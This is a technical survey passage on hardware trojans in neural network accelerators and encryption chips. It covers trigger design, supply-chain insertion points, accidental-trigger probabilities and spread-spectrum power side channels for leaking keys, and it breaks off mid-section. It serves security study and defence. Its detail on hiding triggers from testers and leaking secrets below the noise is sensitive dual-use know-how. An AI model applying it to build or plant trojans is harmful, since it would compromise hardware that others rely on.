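# Hardware trojans in neural network accelerators: leaking data, corrupting results and draining the battery

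## What a hardware trojan is and where it can sit in a neural network accelerator

A hardware trojan is a hidden, malicious change to a chip's circuits. Someone involved in the chip's design or manufacture inserts it, and the chip passes its tests and goes into a product. Later, under a chosen condition, the chip leaks data, computes wrong results or wastes power. Most of the older research concerned processors and encryption chips. Since the late 2010s, researchers have also studied trojans in neural network accelerators, which are chips, or parts of chips, that run neural networks quickly and with little energy.

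Neural networks are now used to read medical scans and help drive cars, and the software checks around them depend on the chip computing correctly. Much faulty software can be patched, but *ATTRITION* (2022), a paper on defeating trojan detection, states that a trojan inserted during fabrication cannot be removed from the finished chip.

### How an accelerator runs a network

For the hardware, a neural network is a very long list of multiplications and additions, arranged in layers. Each neuron in a layer takes the numbers $x_1, \ldots, x_N$ that arrive from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight $w_i$ from the network's training, adds up the products together with an offset $\theta$, and passes the sum through a simple function $f$:

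$$f\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i \cdot w_i + \theta\right)$$

A common activation function $f$ is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. The results are the layer's activations (also called feature maps in image networks), which become the inputs of the next layer. To save space and energy, designers often store the weights as 8-bit integers.

Even a neural network that is tiny by present standards can need millions of multiplications per image. In *NeuroAttack*, Venceslai, Marchisio and colleagues (2020) tested a network for handwritten digits with 784 inputs, two layers of 1,200 neurons each and ten outputs. It has about 2.4 million weights, and each requires one multiplication per image. An accelerator spreads this work over many processing elements, small units that each multiply and add, and runs them all at once.

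Much of the engineering goes into keeping these units supplied with numbers. Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025) describe how the data usually moves in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, a survey in the IEEE Circuits and Systems Magazine. The weights and intermediate results of a large network do not fit on the accelerator, so a separate memory chip, the DRAM, stores them. A bus carries them to the accelerator in portions, and small, fast memories called buffers hold each portion while the processing elements work through it. A dedicated circuit then applies the activation function, and the results go back to the buffers or the DRAM for the next layer to use. After the last layer, the chip holds one score, called a logit, for each possible label, and the highest score determines the label. The whole process follows a fixed schedule, without the data-dependent branching of an ordinary program.

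A trojan could touch the numbers at any stop on this route. It could sit in the memory chip itself: Nagarajan, De and colleagues (2020), in *TrappeD*, designed trojans for the support circuits around the DRAM cells, which normally keep reading and writing reliable, and turned those circuits to leaking data and injecting faults. It could sit in the memory controller and alter activations on their way back to the DRAM. Xu, Arafin and Qu (2021), in *Security of Neural Networks from Hardware Perspective*, sort the attacks they found by four locations:

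- at the input, a trojan can reset the incoming data to zero;
- in the computation block, it can drop some of the multiplications or add gates to the activation function;
- in the intermediate data, it can cut the number of bits or add a disturbance;
- at the output, it can switch in a wrong label.

Lee and colleagues also list the clock, whose pulses keep the circuits in step, and the network of connections between processing elements. A trojan's location also determines how much of the computation a single change affects. A flipped bit in one stored weight alters one connection (or one filter value, in an image network). A faulty processing element corrupts every calculation scheduled on it, and during a run these may belong to many neurons in several layers. A trojan that only leaks data is simpler in one respect, because it doesn't have to change any values. It needs a wire to tap and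 a way to send the values out.

### Trigger and payload

*HarTBleed* (De, Khan and colleagues, 2020) defines a hardware trojan as a malicious modification that enters a circuit during design or manufacture and makes the chip perform undesirable operations. Like most of the literature, it divides a trojan into a trigger, which is the condition that makes the trojan act, and a payload, which is what the trojan then does.

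The trigger keeps the trojan hidden during testing. Engineers simulate a design before manufacture and test the chips that come back, and they would probably notice a payload that worked all the time. So the attacker picks a condition that testers are unlikely to produce by accident, such as a peculiar input image, a rare sequence of inputs or an odd run of memory accesses. Lee and colleagues also report a few trojans that are always on, which escape notice because their payloads affect only certain images.

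An attacker can choose the trigger and the payload largely independently. *FINN-Tro* (2026), an attack on accelerators generated by an automatic design tool, creates six trojans by pairing two counter-based triggers with three payloads. One payload adds a bias in the network's last layer, one subtracts a bias, and one swaps output scores. Payloads also differ in how their effect leaves the chip. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Hardware Trojans Design* (2016) separates trojans that use only the normal inputs and outputs, including indicator lights, from trojans that also use side channels (power use, timing or radiation).

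Lee and colleagues describe trojans as added circuits, and the 2016 paper uses the extra circuitry to distinguish a trojan from an exploit, a loophole in a specification or implementation that an attacker can use, such as a predictable encryption key. But Ender, Ghandali and colleagues (2017), in *The First Thorough Side-Channel Hardware Trojan*, built a trojan into a protected encryption circuit without adding or removing any logic gates. Once triggered, the circuit leaks enough through side channels for an attacker to recover the key. A definition that requires extra circuitry would exclude this trojan, which seems wrong. A better test is whether somebody deliberately changed the design and hid the change.

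### Who could make the change

Few companies make a chip from start to finish. Venceslai and colleagues list design houses, fabrication plants, suppliers of third-party IP and vendors of design software among those involved, and these are often all different firms. Each handles the design in a different form, so each has different opportunities to insert a trojan.

Third-party IP is a circuit design that one company buys from another and builds into its own chip. The supplier can insert a trojan before delivering the design. *CRESS* (2026), a scheme for rating such attacks, examines a chip that Hepp and Sigl had manufactured, an open-source microcontroller with post-quantum cryptography circuits and four trojans. It assumes that the attacker supplies the microcontroller's base design. One of the trojans leaks arbitrary data through power use or electromagnetic radiation. *CRESS* rates the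 necessary intrusion into the supply chain as high, because the attacker must be able to read and rewrite both the circuit description and its compiler. Picking up the leaked signal takes only standard laboratory equipment. The chip contained no neural hardware, but accelerators also contain third-party blocks, so a supplier could insert a trojan in the same way.

Anyone inside the design house who can edit the design's source can do what an IP supplier can. The house itself may also be the attacker. *Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) assumes that it is. Neurons in a spiking network exchange brief pulses instead of continuous numbers. The accelerator's provider prepares one neuron circuit so that a particular pattern of pulses makes it fire continuously, then delivers the chip to an unsuspecting customer.

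Design software is a less obvious way to insert a trojan. *FINN-Tro* describes an attack on FINN, a tool that generates a circuit to run a trained network with low-precision weights. The attack inserts the trojan into the last layer while FINN is writing the code for the circuit. It doesn't change the weights, so inspecting the trained model won't reveal it. On a PYNQ-Z1, a small FPGA board, the infected accelerator lost accuracy as intended while running at close to its normal speed. None of the checks in the existing design flow detected the trojan, but the paper leaves tests against dedicated verification checkers to future work.

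A foundry receives the design as a layout, a geometric drawing of every layer of the chip. De and colleagues place their attacker at the foundry. They argue that it has the raw design and can find large filler areas on the chip with room for a few extra transistors. The layout comes without an explanation of the circuits, so someone at the foundry has to work them out from the shapes to learn what each wire carries.

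An FPGA gives attackers another opportunity to insert a trojan, because its logic is configured after manufacture. Anyone who can replace the configuration file, or bitstream, can change the circuit without altering the silicon. *Interdiction in Practice* (2019), which describes a trojan against a high-security USB flash drive, cites earlier work that inserted trojans by editing the bitstream directly. Interdiction means intercepting a device on its way to the buyer, so the attacker need not be part of the supply chain. The owner of an FPGA can load a clean bitstream, while the owner of an ASIC cannot because its logic is fixed. However, this helps little if a compromised design tool produced the only available bitstream.

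How much the attacker knows about the network matters as much as access, and published attacks differ considerably in how much knowledge they assume. Venceslai and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the system's architecture and all its internal parameters, but not the training data or training settings. This is plausible for someone at the company that trains the network and commissions the chip. It is a strong assumption for a foundry that makes a general-purpose accelerator, since the customer may choose the network years later and load its weights from memory. On such a chip, a given neuron also has no fixed location, because the schedule decides which processing element computes it. The 2025 spiking-network attack therefore also corrupts the compiler that maps the network onto the hardware, so that an important neuron is assigned to the prepared circuit. *HAMLOCK* (2025) has two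 versions. Where the chip has a circuit for each neuron, the attacker puts the trojan directly into the circuits for the chosen neurons. Where neurons share processing elements, the attacker infects a few of these elements and arranges for the chosen neurons to run there. Controlling where neurons run requires influence over the software as well as the chip, so fewer people could carry out such an attack.

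### Attacks that look similar

A model backdoor is hidden behaviour that makes a network misclassify inputs carrying a chosen mark. Attackers usually plant it through the training data. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, reproduce a well-known example in which a network mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign when it carries a yellow square. This backdoor lies in the weights, so it travels with the model file to any chip that runs it, and replacing the file with a clean one removes it. A hardware trojan in the chip can cause the same misbehaviour even when the weights are clean. It remains when the owner changes the model, although a trojan tailored to one set of weights may do little with another. *HAMLOCK* describes an attack split between the model and the chip. The model contains neurons that respond to the mark,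 and a circuit in the chip monitors the size of their activations. When the activations pass a threshold, the circuit adds a large bias to the score of the label the attacker wants.

Fault injection can produce the effects of a trojan on a chip that doesn't contain one. The attacker disturbs the chip from outside while it runs. A glitch in the clock or the supply voltage makes circuits miss their timing, and a laser or an electromagnetic pulse can flip bits. Rowhammer doesn't require physical access. A program reads certain rows of a DRAM over and over until electrical interference flips bits in the neighbouring rows. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which flipping about 20 bits this way took at most 100 seconds. A trojan is built into the chip beforehand, so the attacker later needs at most an input that sets off the trigger. Venceslai and colleagues call their payload fault injection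 because it flips bits in the weights, but a hidden circuit flips them, so it is a trojan.

When several customers share one FPGA in the cloud, one of them can load a circuit that disturbs the common power supply and causes errors in another customer's accelerator. This attack is awkward to classify because the circuit is malicious hardware, but nobody has altered the victim's design. Lee and colleagues classify it as fault injection, which seems right.

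An ordinary side channel requires no tampering. A chip's power use varies with the data it processes, so an observer with good measurements can infer the data. This is difficult on accelerators because hundreds or thousands of processing elements draw current at the same time and their signals blur together. Lee and colleagues report one attempt to recover weights from a commercial accelerator that did not fully succeed even on very basic networks. Someone who can alter the chip can avoid this problem by adding a circuit that makes the chip's power use carry a chosen secret. This is called a trojan side channel. It is a type of covert channel, which is a hidden path that someone builds or uses on purpose to send information out.

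### Three kinds of harm, and the evidence for each

Security engineers classify harms by whether they affect confidentiality, integrity or availability, and Lee and colleagues apply this classification to accelerators. Confidentiality covers the user's input, the weights and the design of the network, which may have cost its owner a great deal to develop. Integrity means that the network gives the answers it should. Availability means that the device works when someone needs it, so a flat battery or a delay harms availability. *Evaluating Coherence-exploiting Hardware Trojan* describes a trojan that slows the whole system by flooding a chip's internal connections with memory traffic, though not on neural hardware.

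These categories overlap in practice. A trojan that disturbs the clock may cause wrong answers or stop the chip from working, depending on how severe the disturbance is. An attacker who has stolen the weights can use them to compute inputs that make the network give wrong answers.

In their survey, Lee and colleagues list three ways trojans can harm a neural accelerator, though most of the work they cite for these is not about neural accelerators. Trojans can act as hidden channels that leak information (Lin and colleagues, 2009; De and colleagues), flip bits and rewire logic gates to produce faulty outputs (Venceslai and colleagues; Yang and colleagues, 2020), and drain the battery (Becker and colleagues, 2011).

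| Cited work | Harm | Target | Neural? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, 2009 | Leaking information | Encryption hardware | No |
| De and colleagues | Leaking information | Simulated general-purpose processor | No |
| Venceslai and colleagues | Flipped bits | Small image networks, simulated in software | Yes, but no chip |
| Yang and colleagues, 2020 | Rewiring | Connections inside an accelerator for image networks | Yes |
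| Becker and colleagues, 2011 | Battery drain | Entries for a trojan-design challenge | No |

De and colleagues' trojan targets an x86 processor, the kind in ordinary PCs and servers, though the survey cites their paper in a passage about neural hardware. They modelled the processor with a single core in a simulator called GEM5. The trojan's trigger sits in the processor's cache. Its payload corrupts the table that translates a program's memory addresses into physical ones, so that a request for public data returns secret data. The attack doesn't involve a neural network, and many accelerators have no such table.

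The survey's citations for integrity are much more relevant, but its wording is still a little loose. It later describes the trojan from Yang and colleagues as changing the connections between processing elements, which is a coarser change than rewiring logic gates.

This does not make the summary wrong. Lee and colleagues say beforehand that they will draw on work about processors and encryption hardware where they believe it applies to accelerators. That belief is plausible for battery drain, since any battery-powered chip can waste charge. It is harder to justify for leaks, because an encryption key has only 128 or 256 bits, which a slow hidden channel can leak in reasonable time. The weights of the small digit network described above, stored as 8-bit integers, take up about 19 million bits, about 150,000 times as many as the shorter key. But an attacker may settle for less, such as the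 network's layout or the label it gave to a patient's scan.

The survey later cites trojans designed for neural hardware under all three headings. Several corrupt weights, activations or logic. Another, for accelerators that compute inside analogue memory, makes the power use of a large circuit block depend on the secret weights. The survey covers availability least. It lists a trojan that puts glitches into the clock, and the rewiring trojan of Yang and colleagues, as attacks that can harm either integrity or availability. On battery drain, it cites only Becker and colleagues.

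## How a trojan stays dormant until it is triggered

Most trojans need a trigger because a payload that was always active would make the chip fail functional testing, in which engineers feed it inputs and compare its outputs with the known correct ones. In a 2008 contest at the Polytechnic Institute of NYU, student teams received the source code of an encryption device called Alpha and had a month to hide as many trojans in it as they could. Each team's altered device, running on an FPGA board, had to pass functional tests, draw the same power as the original and get through a brief code inspection. *A case study in hardware Trojan design and implementation* (Baumgarten, Steffen and colleagues, 2010) describes the winning entry.

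A trigger can also fail by never going off. In *A Stealthy Hardware Trojan Exploiting the Architectural Vulnerability of Deep Learning Architectures*, Odetola, Mohammed and Hasan (2019) criticize earlier trojans that react to a special input image, because the end user may never supply that image. A rarer condition makes testers less likely to find the trojan, but it is only useful to attackers who can still bring it about. Baumgarten and colleagues therefore sort their designs by whether the attacker can handle the device, get near it, or only reach it over a communication channel. An attacker with no contact has to rely on an outside event, such as the room temperature or the number of bits the device has encrypted.

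Lee and colleagues note that most work on trojans in neural accelerators assumes the attacker has some control over the network's inputs. This is plausible for a camera in a car, because anybody can put a sticker on a road sign, but less plausible for a hospital scanner.

### The odds of an accidental trigger

The simplest trigger in *Hu-Fu* (2018), an attack that combines a specially trained network with altered hardware, is a single wire connected to one of the chip's pins. A tester who set that pin at random would have a 99.9% chance of activating the trojan within ten tries, so this trigger stays hidden only if nobody tests the pin. Most designs instead compare many wires with a fixed pattern. Engineers call such a trigger combinational because it depends only on the wires' current values.

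Suppose the pattern has $k$ bits and every test puts random bits on the wires. A single test matches with probability $2^{-k}$. The probability of at least one match in $N$ independent tests is

$$1-(1-2^{-k})^N$$

For a 32-bit pattern and a billion tests, this comes to about 21%, which is probably too risky for an attacker. If the trojan requires two such patterns in a row, $k$ becomes 64 and the chance falls to about 5 in 100 billion. This takes little extra circuitry, just a second comparison and a little memory to record that the first pattern has occurred. The memory makes this a sequential trigger.

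| Bits in the pattern | Chance of a match in a billion tests | Tests needed for an even chance | Time at 100 million tests a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | practically 100% | 45,000 | under a millisecond |
| 24 | practically 100% | 12 million | about 0.1 seconds |
| 32 | 21% | 3 billion | 30 seconds |
| 48 | 4 in a million | 195 trillion | 23 days |
| 64 | 5 in 100 billion | 13 billion billion | about 4,000 years |

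The times in the table are for a finished chip that makes one comparison per clock cycle. Simulating a design before manufacture is far slower, so engineers can run far fewer tests at that stage.

The number of tests also depends on where the trigger sits. If it checks whole images, each image is one test. If it monitors the numbers entering a processing element, each multiplication is a test. The small digit network from the previous section needs about 2.4 million multiplications per image. If 256 processing elements share them equally, each performs about 9,300 per image, or 93 million over a test set of 10,000 images. Each multiplication combines an 8-bit weight with an 8-bit activation, 16 bits in total. If the values were random, a trigger that responded to one particular pair would go off about 1,400 times during testing. An attacker who places the trigger here therefore needs a longer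 pattern, spread over several multiplications.

### Why real inputs change the estimate

The formula assumes that all patterns are equally likely, but in images they are far from it. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, so four that alternate between pure black and pure white would hardly ever occur in an ordinary photograph. Pictures of handwritten digits on a black background are mostly black, so the 32-bit pattern for four black pixels occurs in practically every one. ReLU has a similar effect inside the network because it produces many zeros.

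For real data, $2^{-k}$ must therefore be replaced with $p$, the probability that the pattern occurs in one of the tester's inputs. The chance of an accidental trigger becomes $1-(1-p)^N$. Even among patterns of the same length, $p$ can range from close to zero to close to one. An attacker can use sample data to look for a short pattern that is very rare. Without that data, they may pick a long pattern that occurs in almost every input.

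Sequences also offer less protection against accidental triggering than the table suggests. Multiplying the odds of two patterns is correct only if the patterns are independent, and successive frames of a video look much alike. Suppose a pattern occurs in one frame in a million, and nine times out of ten it is still there in the next frame. Requiring it twice in a row then lowers the odds from 1 in a million to only 0.9 in a million, whereas with independent frames they would fall to one in a trillion. An attacker who wants the full benefit has to combine inputs that do not normally follow each other.

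Liu, Ye and colleagues (2020) applied sequential triggering to neural hardware in *Sequence Triggered Hardware Trojan in Neural Network Accelerator*. Lee and colleagues describe this trojan as relying on a sequence of rare inputs, rather than the single rare input that triggers other trojans, which makes it harder for testers to detect. How much harder depends on the correlation between inputs, so the 64-bit row of the table is a best case for the attacker. The attacker also has to deliver the whole sequence in order, which is easy with a file upload but much harder with a camera that someone else controls.

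Noise also causes problems for triggers that need an exact match. If the lowest two bits of each pixel in a camera image are effectively random, a pattern of four 8-bit pixels contains eight random bits. Even when the attacker shows the camera the right picture, the pattern matches on average only once in 256 attempts. The trojan could ignore those eight bits, but the remaining 24-bit pattern would almost certainly occur by chance in a billion random tests.

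A mark that covers many pixels is one way around this, because the trigger can respond to its overall shape. *Practical Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Memory Trojaning* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) describes a trojan that recognises a geometric feature of the input image in the traffic between the accelerator and its memory. The trigger still works when the image contains noise or when software has pre-processed it. A camera system may well resize or adjust a picture before the accelerator receives it, and an exact bit pattern would probably not survive that.

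### The Input Interception Attack

Odetola and colleagues designed the Input Interception Attack to trigger in ordinary use, without a special image from the attacker. The attacker is a contractor who turns a trained network into an accelerator. The network's owner gives the contractor the architecture, the weights and some validation images for checking the finished design, but not the training or test data.

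The contractor runs 100 validation images through a simulation of the accelerator and records the outputs of the first fully connected layer, in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer. The contractor then looks for values between three and four standard deviations from the mean, which are rare but do occur. The paper lists 1,833 to 1,943 and −1,906 to −1,746 as suitable ranges. The trojan activates whenever any of the layer's outputs falls within the chosen range.

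Once triggered, the payload replaces the next image with one from the trojan's memory. It never changes a weight or an activation, and the network processes the substitute correctly. The trojan then resets itself and lets real images through until it is triggered again.

The experiments used LeNet, a small network, on the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, and another network on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes. Of 1,000 images, 20 activated the trojan, but the paper doesn't give separate rates for the two networks. On an FPGA, the trojan increased the number of lookup tables, the small units that hold the chip's logic, by 0.9% for LeNet and about 2% for the CIFAR-10 network. It needed no extra memory blocks or multipliers, and it increased processing time by less than 0.03%.

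The measured rate also shows why an attacker needs real data. In a bell curve, about 0.26% of values lie between three and four standard deviations from the mean, counting both sides. With 120 independent neurons, as in a layer of the classic LeNet, the trojan would then activate on about 27% of images. The actual rate was far lower, so either the outputs did not follow independent bell curves or the chosen ranges covered only part of that band.

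Even so, 2% is high for a trojan that has to stay hidden. With $p = 0.02$, 100 new images would have an 87% chance of setting it off at least once. A tester who compared every answer with the original software's would probably notice a discrepancy within a few hundred images. But the contractor has the validation images and could choose a range that none of them reaches. The attack's secrecy therefore seems to depend on the owner testing the accelerator only with images the contractor already has. It also depends on those images resembling the real ones, since otherwise the ranges would be in the wrong place.

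The trigger needs no outside help, but the attacker can't choose which image the trojan replaces, so the attack suits general sabotage better than making a particular car misread a particular sign. The paper doesn't report the infected accelerators' accuracy, so the damage from the replaced images is unclear. Its argument that competing trojans need additional hardware once they become active is hard to accept because a finished chip contains all its circuits from the start. An active payload may draw more power, but it doesn't take up more space. Lee and colleagues cite FeSHI (2021), a later attack by Odetola's group that also looks for values around the three-standard-deviation limit.

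### Triggers that count

A trojan triggered by a counter doesn't need an unusual input. It counts clock cycles, images or some other event, and the payload starts at a preset total. Both triggers in *FINN-Tro* are of this type. The formula for accidental triggering doesn't apply, because whether a counter goes off during a test depends only on how long the test runs.

Each extra bit in the counter doubles the time before the trojan activates. At 100 million clock cycles a second, a 32-bit counter reaches its limit after 43 seconds and a 48-bit counter after almost 33 days. If the trojan counts images instead and the accelerator processes 30 a second, a 32-bit counter takes about four and a half years of continuous use. An ordinary counter loses its count when the power goes off, so the 48-bit counter that needs 33 days would never reach its limit on a device that restarts every night. The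 attacker also has to set the limit before the chip leaves the factory and can't postpone the attack later.

In *Hardware Trojan Design and Detection with Formal Verification to Deep Neural Network*, Chen, Huang and colleagues studied rare-value triggers, time-related triggers and a hybrid of the two in a hardware neural network for MNIST digits. A hybrid could, for example, start counting only after a rare value appears. Running the chip for a long time would then not be enough to expose the trojan, and a tester who happened to produce the rare value might stop before the count ended.

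Other triggers count how often the accelerator accesses one memory address. According to Lee and colleagues, accelerators normally move through their addresses in a standard pattern that depends on how the data flow is organised. Many accesses to the same address in a short time would be abnormal, so functional tests are unlikely to produce them. In a digital accelerator, the trigger needs dedicated circuitry to detect these accesses, which makes the trojan easier to find.

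Some newer types of memory can serve as the counter. Resistive memory stores data as the electrical resistance of tiny cells, and repeated reading makes that resistance drift. Nagarajan, Khan and Ghosh (2019) used emerging memories of this kind for a family of triggers called *ENTT*. Lee and colleagues explain that the drift changes the delay or voltage of the readout, so the trojan can detect repeated accesses without a separate digital counter. They consider this particularly relevant to accelerators that compute inside analogue memory, where the cells that store the weights also take part in the multiplication. The drift should also survive a restart, unlike the total in an ordinary counter, because resistive memory keeps its contents without power.

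Normal use could set off such a trigger in a neural accelerator, because the chip reads its weights again for every image and so accesses the same cells many times. The attacker would have to choose an address that the network rarely uses, or distinguish a rapid burst of reads from the normal schedule. A specially made image probably wouldn't produce that burst, because an accelerator with a fixed schedule reads the same addresses whatever the image shows. The attacker would need some influence over the software that runs on the chip.

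### Trojans without a trigger circuit

Lee and colleagues give two examples of trojans that are always on but affect only certain images. One changes a network's weights. The other uses logic locking, a protection against dishonest foundries. The chip's designer adds extra inputs to the circuit, and the chip works properly only when these inputs receive the right secret key.

*Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes how a foundry can use logic locking to create a trojan. Many locking schemes make each wrong key corrupt the output for only a small fraction of possible inputs, in order to resist a standard attack that recovers the key by ruling out wrong ones. A foundry can therefore search for a wrong key whose errors fall on inputs with a particular feature. The foundry doesn't have the training data, so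 in this attack it exploits features to which the network's neurons already respond strongly.

On the largest accelerator tested, one such key reduced accuracy by 74% for the inputs the attacker chose and by 1.7% on average for all others. The smaller loss would be easy to miss in a simple accuracy test. For a network that is right 90% of the time, chance alone typically shifts the accuracy measured on 1,000 images by about one percentage point. Comparing individual answers with those of a correctly unlocked chip would be much more sensitive.

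If a trigger is the condition that makes a trojan act, this attack has one, because the large errors occur only when the input has the chosen feature. The network's own neurons detect that feature, with no separate circuit to detect it and switch on a payload. It is less obvious that the attack involves a hardware trojan, because the foundry can leave the circuit as the designer drew it and only needs the chip to run with the wrong key. The closest comparison is secretly replacing an FPGA's configuration file, which counts as inserting a trojan, and it seems reasonable to treat the key in the same way.

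A circuit that continuously encodes a secret in the chip's power use, whatever the input, is harder to classify. It has no trigger in either sense. De and colleagues divide a trojan into a trigger and a payload, which seems to exclude this circuit. Baumgarten and colleagues require only a malicious modification that compromises the integrity of the original design, and their definition is better here. The circuit also passes the previous section's test, since the change is deliberate and hidden. It doesn't need a trigger to escape functional tests because all of the chip's normal outputs remain correct.

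## How hidden channels carry secrets out of a chip

Functional tests check only a chip's outputs, but the current it draws, the radiation it gives off and the time it takes over each task can also carry information. Types of leak differ in whether somebody intended them and whether they need an added circuit.

Ordinary side channels are unintentional. They arise because a circuit uses much of its power to switch wires between 0 and 1, and the data determine which wires switch.

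A covert channel is deliberate, but it doesn't require new hardware. In *Intentional and Unintentional Side-Channels in Embedded Systems*, Becker (2014) added a few instructions to an encryption program so that the processor's power use carried a hidden mark. Fewer than 100 measurements were enough to detect it. The mark was meant to help the program's owner prove that somebody had copied it.

A trojan side channel always needs an added circuit, which makes the chip's power use carry the secret.

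| Channel | Is the leak intended? | Does it need an added circuit? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side channel | No | No | Power use that varies with the data |
| Covert channel | Yes | Not necessarily | Extra instructions that vary a processor's power use |
| Trojan side channel | Yes | Yes | A hidden circuit that draws current according to a key |

### Hiding a bit below the noise

The attacker wants a signal that they can read and a tester can't. Spread-spectrum transmission, which Becker compares to the military GPS signal, makes this possible. The trojan spreads each secret bit over many clock cycles, following a code that only the attacker knows. In any single cycle, the signal is far weaker than the noise.

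Let the code be a random-looking sequence of values $c_i$, each either $+1$ or $-1$, with one value for every clock cycle. Let $b$ be the secret bit, written as $+1$ for a 1 and $-1$ for a 0. The added circuit draws slightly more power than average when $b \cdot c_i$ is $+1$ and slightly less when it is $-1$. After the attacker subtracts the average, the power measured in cycle $i$ is

$$p_i = a\,b\,c_i + n_i$$

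where $a$ is the amplitude of the signal and $n_i$ is the noise, with standard deviation $\sigma$. The noise includes the power that the rest of the chip uses for its normal work. The attacker multiplies each measurement by the matching code value and averages over $N$ cycles. Since $c_i^2 = 1$, this gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\,p_i = a\,b + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\,n_i$$

The secret bit now contributes the same amount in every cycle, while the noise partly cancels. If the noise in different cycles is independent, its average has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. The signal-to-noise ratio after $N$ cycles is therefore

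$$\frac{a\sqrt{N}}{\sigma}$$

A signal at 1% of the noise has a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.01 in a single cycle. Averaging over $N$ = 90,000 cycles multiplies this by $\sqrt{N}$ = 300, which raises the ratio to 3. The attacker reads the bit from the sign of the average, and noise reverses that sign about once in 740 bits. A 128-bit key would arrive without errors about 84% of the time. With 250,000 cycles per bit, the ratio rises to 5 and errors become very rare.

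| Signal as a share of the noise | Cycles per bit for a ratio of 3 | Time per bit at 100 million cycles a second | Time for a 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 9 microseconds | about 1 millisecond |
| 1% | 90,000 | 0.9 milliseconds | 0.12 seconds |
| 0.1% | 9 million | 90 milliseconds | 12 seconds |
| 0.01% | 900 million | 9 seconds | 19 minutes |

A signal half as strong takes four times as long to read. Attackers can usually wait that long for a key, so they can make the signal very weak.

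Someone who averages the same measurements without the code gains nothing from a longer recording, because the signal's positive and negative contributions cancel just as the noise does. The ratio stays near 0.01.

The attacker also has to know where in the code the recording begins. Becker solves this by sliding the code along the recording and calculating the correlation at every position. Testing many positions raises the ratio the attacker needs, because noise alone would exceed a ratio of 3, in either direction, at an average of about 2.7 out of every 1,000 wrong positions.

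Becker tested the technique with a harmless mark in an encryption circuit on an FPGA. When the circuit was idle, he could detect the mark from about 100 clock cycles. When it was encrypting continuously, he used a recording of 250,000 cycles. If he needed all 250,000, the formula implies that the noise was about 50 times as strong as when idle.

### The first trojan side channels

*Trojan Side Channels* (Lin, Kasper and colleagues, 2009), presented at CHES, a conference on cryptographic hardware, describes two trojans that leak keys from encryption circuits. Both are designed for targets that already resist ordinary power analysis and reverse engineering, so the attacker can't simply measure the key. The trojan has to be small and always on, and only its builder should be able to read the leak.

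One design uses the spread-spectrum method directly. A small generator produces the code, and the trojan combines a different version of it with each of eight key bits. Each bit also has its own leakage circuit, a group of memory elements whose switching uses power. All eight bits leak at the same time, and the attacker separates them by correlating the recording with each version of the code in turn, much as some mobile phone networks let several callers share a frequency.

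The other design uses the data that the chip is encrypting in place of a code generator. It sits in the part of an AES-128 circuit that derives further keys from the main 128-bit key. AES is the most widely used encryption standard. The trojan combines a few bits of these derived keys with selected bits of the input, and the result controls the leakage circuit. An attacker who knows the inputs can calculate the expected power use for each possible value of the key bits, then pick the value that best matches the measurements. The arithmetic is the same as before, except that $N$ is now the number of encryptions rather than clock cycles.

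Here the attacker's secret is which input bits the trojan uses, and in what order. AES processes 128 bits at a time, so there are about $2^{55}$ ways to choose eight of them in order and about $2^{110}$ ways to choose 16. Lin and colleagues ran this trojan on an FPGA at 24 MHz and tested guesses of the key against 20,000 power traces, which are recordings of the chip's power use over time. According to Becker, the whole trojan took roughly 20 gates.

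Lin and colleagues describe how an evaluator who can set the key could discover the generator's random-looking code. The evaluator averages many traces with a fixed key, changes one key bit, averages again and subtracts one average from the other. Everything that doesn't depend on that bit cancels, leaving the code. The evaluator can then reconstruct the generator and read the channel as easily as the attacker. The method relies on the code repeating from one trace to the next, so Lin and colleagues suggest starting the generator from the input data. They left detection experiments and ASIC versions to later work.

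It was also unclear whether a foundry could add such a circuit. Becker called this an open research problem in 2014, because the foundry has to find space in a finished layout and route new wires through it. *A Side-Channel Hardware Trojan in 65nm CMOS with 2µW precision* presents a prototype ASIC with a trojan that can leak several bits at once. The trojan was inserted through an engineering change order, a standard procedure for making late corrections to a layout. This makes the foundry a much more credible attacker than it was in 2014.

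*Implementing hardware Trojans* (Becker, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2011) describes the team's entries for the CSAW Embedded System Challenge 2010, a contest in designing trojans. Some used side channels to leak the secret key from the contest's reference design, and another drained the battery. The team also reports building a trigger that responded to the delays between inputs rather than to the inputs themselves, so a test that supplied the right values at the wrong times would not have set it off.

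In all of these power-based leaks, the chip still produces the correct encrypted text because the added circuit reads the key without changing it. That circuit sends its result only to the leakage circuit, which is not connected to the chip's normal outputs.

### Reopening a leak that the designers had closed

Many encryption chips use masking to protect against power analysis. To mask a secret bit $x$, the chip generates a random bit $m$ and processes $m$ and $x \oplus m$ separately. The symbol $\oplus$ means exclusive or, which gives 1 when the two bits differ. Each of the two values is random by itself, so the power used to process either one does not depend on $x$.

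An attacker can get around masking by leaking the mask $m$ instead of the key. Becker describes a trojan that did this in a masked AES circuit. With the mask values, the attacker could attack the chip as though it were unmasked. Evaluators often look for power use that depends on the key. Their tests would probably miss this leak, because the mask is random and changes with every encryption.

Becker also designed a trojan that added no transistors or wires. He altered the doping, the impurities that determine how a transistor conducts, in a few transistors of an AES component. For one combination of inputs, the altered gate lets extra current flow from the supply to ground. Its output voltage stays close to zero, so the next gate still reads a 0 and the result is correct. In simulation, the attacker's model of this extra current had a correlation of 0.997 with the power use for the right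 key. The standard attacks that Becker tried worked no better on the altered circuit than on the clean one. But the simulation had no measurement noise and covered only this component, so a real attack would be harder.

Ghandali, Moos and colleagues (2020), in *Side-Channel Hardware Trojan for Provably-Secure SCA-Protected Implementations*, had chips manufactured with their trojan. It builds on the idea of Ender and colleagues, whose circuit leaks without any added or removed gates. The trojan targets a masked design of PRESENT, a small cipher for devices with little computing power. The masked design has a mathematical proof of security against basic power analysis.

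The design splits each secret value into three random shares that combine to give the original:

$$x = x_1 \oplus x_2 \oplus x_3$$

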